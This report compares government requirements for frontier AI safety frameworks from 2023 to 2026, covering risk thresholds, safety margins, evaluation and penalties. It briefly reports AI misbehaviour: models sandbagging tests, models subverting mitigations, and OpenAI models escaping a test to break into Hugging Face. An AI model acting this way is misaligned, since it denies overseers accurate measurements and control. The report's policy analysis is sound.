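# How the Required Elements of Government Frontier AI Safety Guidance Changed, 2023 to 2026

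## The government texts and how to compare them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and manages severe risks from its most capable models: what it tests for, which results it would consider too dangerous, and what it does when a model produces them. A few companies began writing frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Since then, governments have told developers, with growing force, what the frameworks should contain and what else developers should do about the same risks. Four texts mark the main steps: a British government paper of October 2023, the commitments companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice of July 2025, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of September 2025. Other American states have since followed California.

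The British government used the term "AI safety policies", the EU Code uses "Safety and Security Framework" and SB 53 uses "frontier AI framework". This report calls all of them "safety frameworks".

The definition of "frontier" determines who is covered. The British and Seoul texts define frontier AI in almost the same words, as highly capable general-purpose AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard changes whenever a company releases a better model, which does little harm in a voluntary text. Legislators wanted a measurable threshold, so they chose the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a computer performs. The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate models below it case by case, according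 to the think tank Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP including any later fine-tuning, so a model can fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones.

### The British paper of October 2023

In September 2023 the British Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Six did so on 27 October: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta (UK Government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). The government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) the same day, partly to help people read and compare the company policies. Officials drew its contents from research institutes, companies and civil society, and addressed it to the very small number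 of organisations at the cutting edge of AI.

The paper covers nine areas. The first, "responsible capability scaling", is the closest to what later texts mean by a safety framework: a company fixes risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. Six more areas come from promises that leading companies had made to the White House in July 2023:

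- model evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would
- reporting and information sharing
- security, including the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model
- a channel for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- identifiers for AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI

The government then added two areas, the prevention and monitoring of misuse and controls on training data.

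The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight items. The British paper covers one of the other two, public reporting of what a model can and cannot do, under its heading on reporting. It has no separate area for the last, a promise to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The paper has no legal status. The government wrote that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", described the paper as a potential menu, and conceded that some of the practices might prove technically infeasible or undesirable. The paper still reads as the strictest of the four texts because it phrases its practices as imperatives ("Conduct thorough risk assessments", "Pre-specify 'risk thresholds'"). It also has no signatories. The six companies published their own policies, but they did not adopt the government's list by doing so.

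### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Seven months later, the British and South Korean governments secured promises from the companies themselves. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Of the 16 signatories, nine were American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI) and two were South Korean (Samsung Electronics and Naver). Cohere came from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The Chinese and Emirati signatures gave the text a wider geographic reach than the other three have.

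AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a public database of AI laws and policies, is a page or two long and groups eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. Paragraphs I to V belong to the first outcome, that companies identify, assess and manage risks. They cover risk assessment, thresholds, mitigations, what happens when a model crosses a threshold, and continued investment in all of these. Paragraph VI, on accountability, covers internal governance. Paragraphs VII and VIII, on transparency, cover publication and the role of outsiders. A list of "current best practices" before the numbered paragraphs repeats the eight items in the 2023 White House commitments nearly word for word.

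Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The commitments set no other hard deadline. They are voluntary and create no supervisor or penalty. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly.

Officials added organisations to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, a few days before the French summit, according to the update log on the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The log showed no later change as of June 2026. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts 20 signatories in *Toward a Federal Framework*, its comparison of nine frameworks, which runs to June 2026.

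### The EU Code of Practice of July 2025

The European text is the first of the four backed by a statute. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the European term for frontier models, to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The code of practice details how providers should do this, which the Act leaves open. Independent experts drafted the code with input from many participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

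The EU Code of Practice has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few covered by Article 55. From here on, "the EU Code" means the Safety and Security chapter. It has ten commitments, each divided into measures. The first is to adopt a framework, and the next three are to identify systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. Two cover safety and security mitigations. The last four cover a report on each model, the allocation of responsibility within the company, the reporting of serious incidents, and documentation.

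Signing is voluntary, and what a signatory gains is legal certainty. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, so a provider that adheres to it can point to that adherence. A provider that stays out still owes everything in Article 55 and has to prove compliance by other means. European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026:

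- large American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow
- other developers: Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Pleias and WRITER
- further signatories: AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA and Open Hippo

xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. Of the 16 companies that made the original Seoul commitments, nine are thus bound to this chapter by signature. Meta is the most prominent of the seven that are not. The count of 21 also overstates the chapter's reach, since many of the smaller signatories have no model that would come under Article 55.

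The obligations began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to take measures, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market, all through its AI Office. It can also fine a provider for breaching the Act, though not for breaching the code itself, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

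### California's SB 53 of September 2025

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding bill by SB 53's author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Newsom commissioned a group of experts to advise on a replacement, and SB 53 followed much of their advice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the SB 1047 provisions that the new bill dropped: a required ability to shut a model down, safety duties that applied before training began, annual audits by independent assessors, a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, and penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

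The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, creates two classes of company. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

All frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers. Only large frontier developers must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten listed topics. They must also summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report and send the state regular summaries of the risks from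 their internal use of models.

California's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, which is narrower than summaries of the law tend to suggest. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but this clause sets no fine for it. Whistleblowers have separate remedies against both classes of developer. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, while the European ceiling is 3 percent. However, a large developer can incur the Californian penalty just by departing from its own framework, so the law gives legal weight to commitments the company wrote itself.

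### The state laws that followed

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and amendments of 27 March 2026 remodelled it on California's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a supervisory office that can make rules, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and sets penalties of $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million. Another law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, describes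 the frameworks and transparency reports that the two states require as identical.

Illinois SB 315 (2026) has a similar structure but requires third-party evaluation, which CSIS notes California and New York both considered and dropped. Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, address who checks AI rather than what a framework contains. SB 813 originally proposed having state-designated private bodies certify developers, and AB 1405 originally proposed a state register of AI auditors.

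### Pressure for change in late 2026

The following sections compare the British, Seoul and EU texts as first issued, SB 53 as enacted, and RAISE as amended in March 2026. The Californian law, SB 53, is under pressure from both OpenAI and the state. In August 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted a tougher version of the law, which it had once opposed, after its own models escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It is unclear whether this request led to any amendment. The state's recommendations for further legislation, published on 18 November, do not change SB 53. They include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

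The federal government has tried for a year to override state AI laws. Its main instruments so far have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, could override state laws where those instruments cannot. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, and most of SB 53 consists of such obligations. One of the bill's two sponsors proposed in November to let more protective state laws stand. SB 53 gives way by its own terms wherever federal law preempts it, so Congress could end the duties it imposes.

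### Force, specificity and three kinds of "added"

In this report, an element is one thing that a government text calls on a developer to write down or do, such as setting thresholds or reporting incidents. Two scales describe how an element appears in a text. They are specific to this report, and no government uses them.

Force is how binding an element is, and it has four levels. An option is something a developer may consider. A pledge is something it has publicly promised, with only its reputation at stake. A compliance route is one way, but not the only way, for it to show that it meets a legal obligation. A duty is something a statute requires. Each element is classified separately, so one text can contain several levels. For example, SB 53 is a statute, but it only encourages developers to report incidents that involve models below the frontier, so that element is an option.

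Specificity is how exactly the text states the element, and it has three levels. The text may only name the element, describe it, or define it precisely enough that two readers with the same facts would agree on whether a developer has met it. The third level is adapted from the British paper, which recommends much the same test for a company's own risk thresholds.

The two scales, force and specificity, often do not rise together. The 2023 paper goes into some detail on what outside evaluators need from a company, including enough time and access to versions of the model without safeguards. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to "using third parties" and leaves the rest to the company. The law has far more force than the paper but is much less specific. A reader who tracks only force will conclude that requirements have tightened steadily since 2023, while one who tracks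 only specificity will conclude that they have thinned out.

The word "added" is similarly ambiguous, because people use it for three different changes. An element can be new, with no counterpart in any earlier text, like SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It can be restored after a later text dropped it, like incident reporting, which appeared in the British paper, was absent from the Seoul text, and returned in the EU Code and SB 53. Or an existing element can be made binding, as happened with writing a framework. An element can also be restored and made binding in the same step. How a change is classified depends on which text is the baseline. Incident reporting looks like a new idea of 2025 when compared with the Seoul text, but like an old idea that gained legal force when compared with the British paper.

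The table shows the force of each main element in each text. A dash means the text does not contain the element. "Route" is short for "compliance route". Most duties in the SB 53 column apply only to large frontier developers.

| Element | UK paper 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU Code 2025 | SB 53 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Option | Pledge | Route | Duty |
| Set risk thresholds | Option | Pledge | Route | Duty |
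| Set risk acceptance criteria | Option | Pledge | Route | – |
| Allow a safety margin | Option | – | Route | – |
| Hold back or pause if safeguards fall short | Option | Pledge | Route | – |
| Assess models for dangerous capabilities | Option | Pledge | Route | Duty |
| Use outside evaluators | Option | Pledge | Route | Duty to disclose only |
| Secure model weights | Option | Pledge | Route | Duty |
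| Assign responsibility inside the company | Option | Pledge | Route | Duty |
| Cover loss of control | Option | – | Route | Duty |
| Cover internal use of models | Option | – | Route | Duty |
| Report incidents to the authorities | Option | – | Route | Duty |
| Report on each model | Option | Pledge | Route | Duty |
| Mark AI-generated content | Option | Pledge | – | – |

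## Risk thresholds, acceptance criteria and the decision to stop

A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk that a developer sets in advance to trigger some action when a model reaches it. All four texts call for thresholds, but they differ on the action. Often it is only additional safeguards, such as tighter security or restricted access. The developer then needs risk acceptance criteria, which are rules for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and has to decide what it will do if the risk is not acceptable. A safety framework that contains thresholds but no acceptance criteria or commitment to stop would comply with California's law.

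### From a trigger to a limit

The UK Government's 2023 paper treated a threshold as a trigger for a response. A company starts with an outcome it wants to avoid (the paper's example is releasing a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud) and translates it into specific observations that a test could produce. The government wanted these observations to be clear enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met the threshold. A company that has decided its response in advance can act as soon as a bad result comes in, and outsiders can check afterwards whether it did.

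The same officials doubted that anyone could do this completely. Evaluation was a young science, and they thought it unlikely that any set of predefined tests would reliably catch every risk. They advised companies to also weigh looser evidence, such as surprising behaviour in exploratory testing, expert forecasts and information from other developers. They expected a gap between what a company wants its threshold to catch and what its tests pick up, and recommended that companies keep revising their thresholds to narrow it. This advice is sensible, but it is in tension with fixing a threshold in advance, and the later texts have the same problem.

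A more practical worry was "overshooting", in which a model goes from well below a threshold to well above it between one test and the next. The paper proposes a buffer threshold, which a company sets below the level it considers dangerous. Reaching the buffer triggers the safeguards, so they are in place before the model becomes dangerous.

When a model reaches a threshold, the company applies the mitigations it promised for that level and then assesses the residual risk, since those mitigations may prove too weak. Officials noted briefly that acceptance criteria "may be used" at this point, as in many other fields, and gave the example of accepting a risk only once it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The phrase comes from British workplace-safety law, where it means roughly that an employer must keep reducing a risk until going further would cost grossly more than it is worth. On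 its own, this criterion sets no upper limit on risk, so a model that is still very dangerous would pass if the company had done everything practicable to make it safer.

The paper recommends that companies be ready to pause training runs, or to reduce access to models already in use, if a model reaches a threshold before the promised mitigations are in place. It suggests they might warn customers that this could happen and plan how to limit the disruption. None of the later texts is this detailed, although a company can withdraw a model much more easily if it has warned the customers who built products on it. The paper also singles out open release, because a developer cannot recall a model that anyone can download.

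The British paper had treated risk thresholds as triggers and suggested preparing to pause, but at Seoul the companies agreed to treat them as limits. According to AGORA's copy of the commitments, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated (paragraph II), explains how it will keep risks within them (paragraph III), and sets out a process for developing or deploying a model further only if it judges that the residual risk would stay below them (paragraph IV). "In the extreme", the company commits not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep the risk below the thresholds.

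The Seoul text is more specific than the British paper in some respects and less in others. Companies must explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk, neither of which the British paper included. However, the Seoul text replaces the test of agreement between observers with a closing remark that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. It also drops the buffer threshold, leaving only a promise to monitor how close a model is to a breach.

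Companies may define their thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting where people use the model. Outsiders will find a threshold that depends on safeguards hard to check, because the company can bring a model back below it by adding a safeguard whose strength nobody else has measured.

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the end of the Seoul summit to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without mitigation. Under both the EU Code and SB 53, developers write their own thresholds instead of applying shared ones.

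### Tiers and safety margins in the EU Code

The EU Code's form of risk threshold is the systemic risk tier, and acceptance criteria now have a commitment to themselves, Commitment 4. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* divides it into two measures. Measure 4.1 covers how a signatory judges whether a risk is acceptable, and Measure 4.2 covers what it does with the answer. Together they amount to a procedure in five steps:

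1. For each systemic risk it has identified, the company defines one or more tiers.
2. It describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
3. It justifies its method, explaining why using the tiers in that way ensures that the risks are acceptable.
4. It applies the tiers to the model, adding a safety margin.
5. It proceeds only if it has found the risks acceptable.

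A company must define the tiers by what the model can do, though it may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Otherwise, a model could pass every tier and the company would have no further threshold to watch for. Where tiers do not suit a risk, the company may use another criterion, unless the risk is on the short list that the Code names.

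The Code's "measurable" criterion corresponds to the British test of agreement between observers but is much less demanding, because a test score is measurable even if two experts disagree about whether the test was fair. The Code is stricter about justification. The British paper has no equivalent of step 3, and the Seoul commitments require a company to explain how it chose its thresholds but not to argue that they are adequate.

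The safety margin is an allowance for error and future change. It must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and account for three sources of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The assessment may have been wrong, for example because testers failed to draw out all the model's capabilities or because similar assessments have been inaccurate. The mitigations may fail because someone circumvents or disables them, or because the model itself subverts them. The British buffer threshold dealt mainly with the first of these. The Code gives no formula or minimum size for the margin.

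Under Measure 4.2, if a model's risks are unacceptable, or the company can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, the company must correct this before proceeding with development, sale or use. It must withhold the model from the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also add safety or security mitigations and then repeat the whole assessment. The Code's list of steps does not mention interrupting a training run, although the rule against proceeding also covers development.

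A signatory whose model reaches a tier may still release it if the signatory puts in place the mitigations that tier calls for and then finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework must describe these mitigations at a high level. The halt applies when the mitigations fall short, much as under paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments. The main difference is that a signatory must now show its reasoning to a regulator, the AI Office, in a report sent before it places the model on the market. The report includes a detailed justification, the safety margins used, the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and an account of how the signatory made the decision.

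Measure 1.1 also requires forecasts. For every risk with tiers, the company must estimate in its framework when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions and uncertainties. The company may use surveys and forecasts made jointly with other developers. The British paper is a weak precedent, since it suggests that companies tell governments before a training run which dangerous capabilities they predict. The Seoul commitments and SB 53 contain nothing similar.

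A forecast gives the company and the AI Office time to prepare mitigations that may take months to build. It also leaves a record, so if a company forecasts that its models will reach a tier in two years and they reach it in eight months, the company will have a harder time defending a narrow safety margin next time.

### California's duty to describe

SB 53 makes thresholds a statutory duty, but the duty is to describe them. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics, three of which bear on thresholds and the decision to release:

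- defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments
- reviewing the assessments, and whether the mitigations are adequate, as part of the decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company

The statute allows several tiers of threshold but does not require them. It also does not require measurable thresholds, a safety margin, or an argument that the thresholds are adequate. Most importantly, it contains no rule for when a developer may deploy a model. A developer could review its mitigations, find them inadequate and release the model anyway without breaking this part of the law, unless its own framework ruled that out.

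The legislature did define catastrophic risk partly by scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A developer therefore cannot set a higher threshold for how large a disaster must be to count. The legislature did not specify how probable such a disaster may be before the developer holds a model back. The definition includes only the phrase "foreseeable and material" risk.

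California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so a commitment to halt is enforceable if the company has written one. If a company promises not to release any model above a certain score without particular safeguards, the Attorney General can sue when it breaks that promise, but a company that promises only to "consider" safeguards has made almost no commitment it could break. On this point, the law creates a poor incentive by exposing a cautious company to more legal risk than one whose commitments are vague.

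Publication may discourage vague frameworks, because anyone can read and criticize them. The EU Code may also discourage them, because its signatories need a framework with a real stopping rule. If a company publishes the same framework to comply with California law, the stopping rule becomes enforceable in California too.

New York's amended RAISE Act follows California here, with one potentially important difference. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the state's new supervisory office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements when it makes rules, while California gave its agency no comparable power. New York might be able to make developers publish more about their thresholds without a new statute.

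### The release bars that lawmakers dropped

Legislators in both states first passed a stronger rule, which prohibited developers from releasing a dangerous model even if their own frameworks allowed it. California's version was in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have prohibited a developer from making a covered model available to the public or to customers if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, meaning roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The same condition applied to the developer's own use of the model for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

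SB 1047 also required the developer's written protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. This resembles the British test of agreement between observers, but applied to the whole protocol and with statutory force. The protocol also had to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would shut its models down completely. SB 53 contains neither requirement.

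Newsom's stated objections were about which systems the bill covered. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill targeted, or more so, and complained that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic cautiously supported it. Neither of Newsom's stated objections was to the rule that a developer should keep an unreasonably dangerous model off the market, but the successor bill omitted that rule.

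The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction as well as a fine, so a court could have ordered a company to stop. By contrast, SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

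Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, only after she and the legislature agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that lawmakers repealed the whole article and wrote a new one rather than define "unreasonable risk". Cooley confirms that the new article dropped the ban on deployment. The first version was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, in March 2026, the same month Hochul signed the replacement.

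Hochul's objection has merit, because a court applying a standard of reasonableness decides after the event, and a developer cannot know beforehand exactly where the line lies. A numerical threshold removes that uncertainty, but its drawback is that the developer picks the number. SB 1047 was meant to combine an outside standard for the decision with a checkable protocol for the steps leading up to it. None of the laws that followed has attempted this combination.

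### One test result under each text

A hypothetical example illustrates the differences. Under a developer's framework, a model reaches the cyber tier when it solves 40 percent of a suite of hacking tasks. A new model, tested with its safeguards switched off, solves 31 percent, so its raw score is nine percentage points below the tier.

The developer adjusts the raw score of 31 percent upward for two reasons. Its earlier models scored higher when other testers gave them better tools and more attempts than in the company's own tests, so it adds 8 points for under-elicitation, the failure to draw out everything a model can do. It adds another 5 points for the gains it expects from further training and new tools before the next scheduled test. The total is 44 percent, which is four points over the threshold.

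| Text | What the developer would write | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| UK paper 2023 | The test result that marks the threshold, any buffer below it, the mitigations it triggers and the residual risk | None that binds |
| Seoul 2024 | How it chose 40 percent, an example of an intolerable situation, and how close the model is | No breach on the raw score, so it may proceed |
| EU Code 2025 | The tier and its justification, the 13-point margin and the reasons for it, the mitigations for the tier, and a forecast | It may proceed only once it finds the risk acceptable with the margin included |
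| SB 53 2025 | Its approach to thresholds, plus a summary of the assessment and its results | None, unless its own framework contains a halt |
| SB 1047 and first RAISE text (both abandoned) | A testing procedure, and records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | No release if the risk is unreasonable, whatever the score |

A company following the British paper could get the same result as under the EU Code by setting a buffer threshold 13 points below the tier, at 27 percent, instead of adding 13 points to the score. The model's 31 percent would cross the buffer and trigger the mitigations. The company would set this buffer before the test. The Code requires a company to give details of its safety margin in the report on the model, which it finishes after the test, and does not expressly require it to fix the size earlier. After seeing the 31 percent, a developer that wanted to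 stay under the tier could decide that 5 points for under-elicitation and 3 for future gains were enough and arrive at 39, though it would have to defend those numbers to the AI Office.

Under the EU Code, the developer that arrives at 44 percent must also explain in writing where the 8 and the 5 came from. It treats the model as having reached the 40 percent tier and applies the mitigations its framework lists for that tier, such as limiting the strongest cyber functions to vetted customers. It then has to allow for those mitigations failing, which the 13 points do not cover because the test measured the model without any. Since the 40 percent tier now arguably counts as reached, the developer would be wise to define a higher one, perhaps at 60 percent, and to estimate when a model will reach it. It is unclear from the Code whether a model "reaches" a tier on its raw score or only with the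 margin added, so another signatory might read that requirement differently.

In California the developer could publish a framework that never mentions 40 percent. When it releases the model, its transparency report must summarise the assessment and the result, and "31 percent, below our threshold" would be a natural summary. Reporting only that would carry some legal risk. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a company whose own staff had put the figure at 44 percent might struggle to show that it published the lower one in good faith. It is unclear how a court would rule. If the company's framework had promised to add a margin and to hold back any model over the tier until certain safeguards were ready, releasing the model without them would clearly be a violation.

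### Who decides what is acceptable

The developer in the example chose the 40 percent threshold itself. If it had chosen 60, the same model with the same margin would have passed easily. Letting developers choose their own thresholds is the most serious weakness of thresholds as governments have used them. A company has a reason to set its threshold high because it bears the losses from delaying a release, while the public bears most of the harm if the release goes wrong.

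In 2023, British officials noted that thresholds often concern risks a company imposes on other people. They therefore suggested that companies consult outsiders, including governments, and publish their thresholds. The Seoul commitments call for input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate". The EU Code requires a signatory only to describe whether outside input affects its decision to proceed and, if so, how, so a signatory can apparently comply by stating that it has no effect.

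The usual defence of thresholds is that setting one in advance restrains a company, even if the company chose the level itself. By the time a test result arrives, the model is finished, customers are waiting, and a competitor may be about to release something similar. A developer with no prior commitment can then persuade itself that a result of 44 percent is tolerable. If it has already published a limit of 40 percent, it has to act on the limit, break it, or change it publicly. This is a good argument, but only if the limit is too precise for the company to reinterpret and the company faces consequences for changing it.

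The EU Code does the most to constrain changes to a developer's safety framework. A signatory must attach a changelog to every update, explaining what changed and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office can then challenge the change, backed by the powers it gained in August 2026. In California, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. That provision does not prevent the developer from raising a threshold, releasing a model the following week and publishing its justification before the 30 days end. The Seoul signatories committed only to giving their reasons publicly.

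In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, Anthropic pledged to pause development if adequate safeguards were not in place. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, weakened that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change was public and journalists reported it, so the commitment made the retreat visible but did not prevent it.

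SB 53 would not have prevented the same change in a framework published under it, and the state could then have held the company only to the weaker promise. The change is harder to reconcile with the Seoul pledge and Measure 4.2 of the EU Code. Anthropic has signed both, and neither contains an exception for a company that is behind its competitors. For models covered by the EU Code, Anthropic is still committed to proceeding only if the risks are acceptable.

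A complete ban on moving thresholds would be a mistake, because tests improve and some of the thresholds that companies set in 2023 or 2024 were surely wrong. But correcting a threshold between models differs from raising it because a finished model has just crossed it. A rule that lets a company raise a threshold only for models it has not yet tested would allow the first and prevent the second, but none of the four texts contains such a rule.

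## Model evaluation, outside checks, security and internal governance

A threshold has an effect only if the developer's tests detect that a model has reached it and someone acts on the result. All four texts therefore address how a developer tests its models, which outsiders check its work, how it prevents theft of a model, and who inside the company is responsible. The rules on outside checks have changed the most. The EU Code kept most of the British paper's detail on what an outside evaluator needs, while the Seoul commitments and SB 53 dropped nearly all of it. In 2026 American lawmakers took up outside checks again, but they focused mainly on audits of the company, whereas the British paper had concentrated on tests of the model.

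### Evaluation: from a timetable to a standard of quality

Model evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave. The UK Government's 2023 paper was mostly about what to test and when. It listed dangerous capabilities (hacking, deception, help with making weapons), harms to society such as bias, and the security of the system itself. It also listed controllability, which concerns whether a model uses its abilities in ways that neither its users nor its developer want. The paper spread the testing over four stages:

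- Before training, the company tests earlier or comparable models to learn how dangerous capabilities grow with model size.
- During training, it tests at checkpoints it has fixed beforehand, and may pause or adjust the run if the results are bad.
- Before release, it tests most extensively, with more effort for a riskier release.
- After release, it tests at regular intervals, especially after a major update, and may limit access or withdraw the new version.

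The early tests make the later ones more informative. A company can use its smaller models to predict how well the next one will hack, then compare that prediction with the results during training. If the prediction was badly wrong, the company's other predictions deserve less trust.

The paper has much less on what makes a good test. Many relevant properties of models had no accepted test, so officials recommended that companies help develop better methods and share them, except where sharing would be dangerous.

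At Seoul the companies kept a loose version of the timetable. In paragraph I of AGORA's copy of the commitments, they promise to assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. These assessments should consider evaluation results, but again only "as appropriate". A separate list of best practices commits the companies to red teaming for severe and novel threats but doesn't specify how or when.

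The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is the first of the four texts to set a standard for the tests themselves. Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, going beyond best practice. Best practice is what the providers of these models accept as best, so a signatory cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use it too. The Code does not list state-of-the-art tests, so a company and the AI Office could reasonably disagree about whether a particular test qualifies.

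Appendix 3 is more concrete. It requires evaluations to have three properties:

- Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test setting. A company can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, and precautions against the model having seen the test questions in training.
- External validity means that the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company can document how the test environment differs from the real world.
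- Reproducibility means that other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

In the previous section's example, a developer's model solved 31 percent of a suite of hacking tasks, against a tier of 40 percent. How confidently the developer can place the model below that tier depends on the number of tasks. Suppose the suite has 100 independent tasks that fairly represent the kind of hacking the developer is worried about. The usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 / 100), or about 9 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be from 22 to 40 percent. The developer could barely distinguish this model from one at the tier. With 400 tasks, the margin falls to about 4.5 points, and the top of the range is 35.5 percent, well below the tier.

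A larger suite would not improve external validity. If none of the tasks includes a defender who notices the intrusion and responds, the score may overstate what the model could do to a real company, whether the suite has 100 tasks or 400.

The Code also sets a minimum for elicitation, so that tests do not understate what a model can do. Testers must match the skill of the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios and give the model the kind of tools it is expected to have in products. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test. In the example, the developer added 8 points for under-elicitation. Under Appendix 3, the developer should first give its own testers the better tools and extra attempts that other testers had used on its earlier models. The measured score would probably rise, and the allowance could then shrink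 to cover only the remaining uncertainty.

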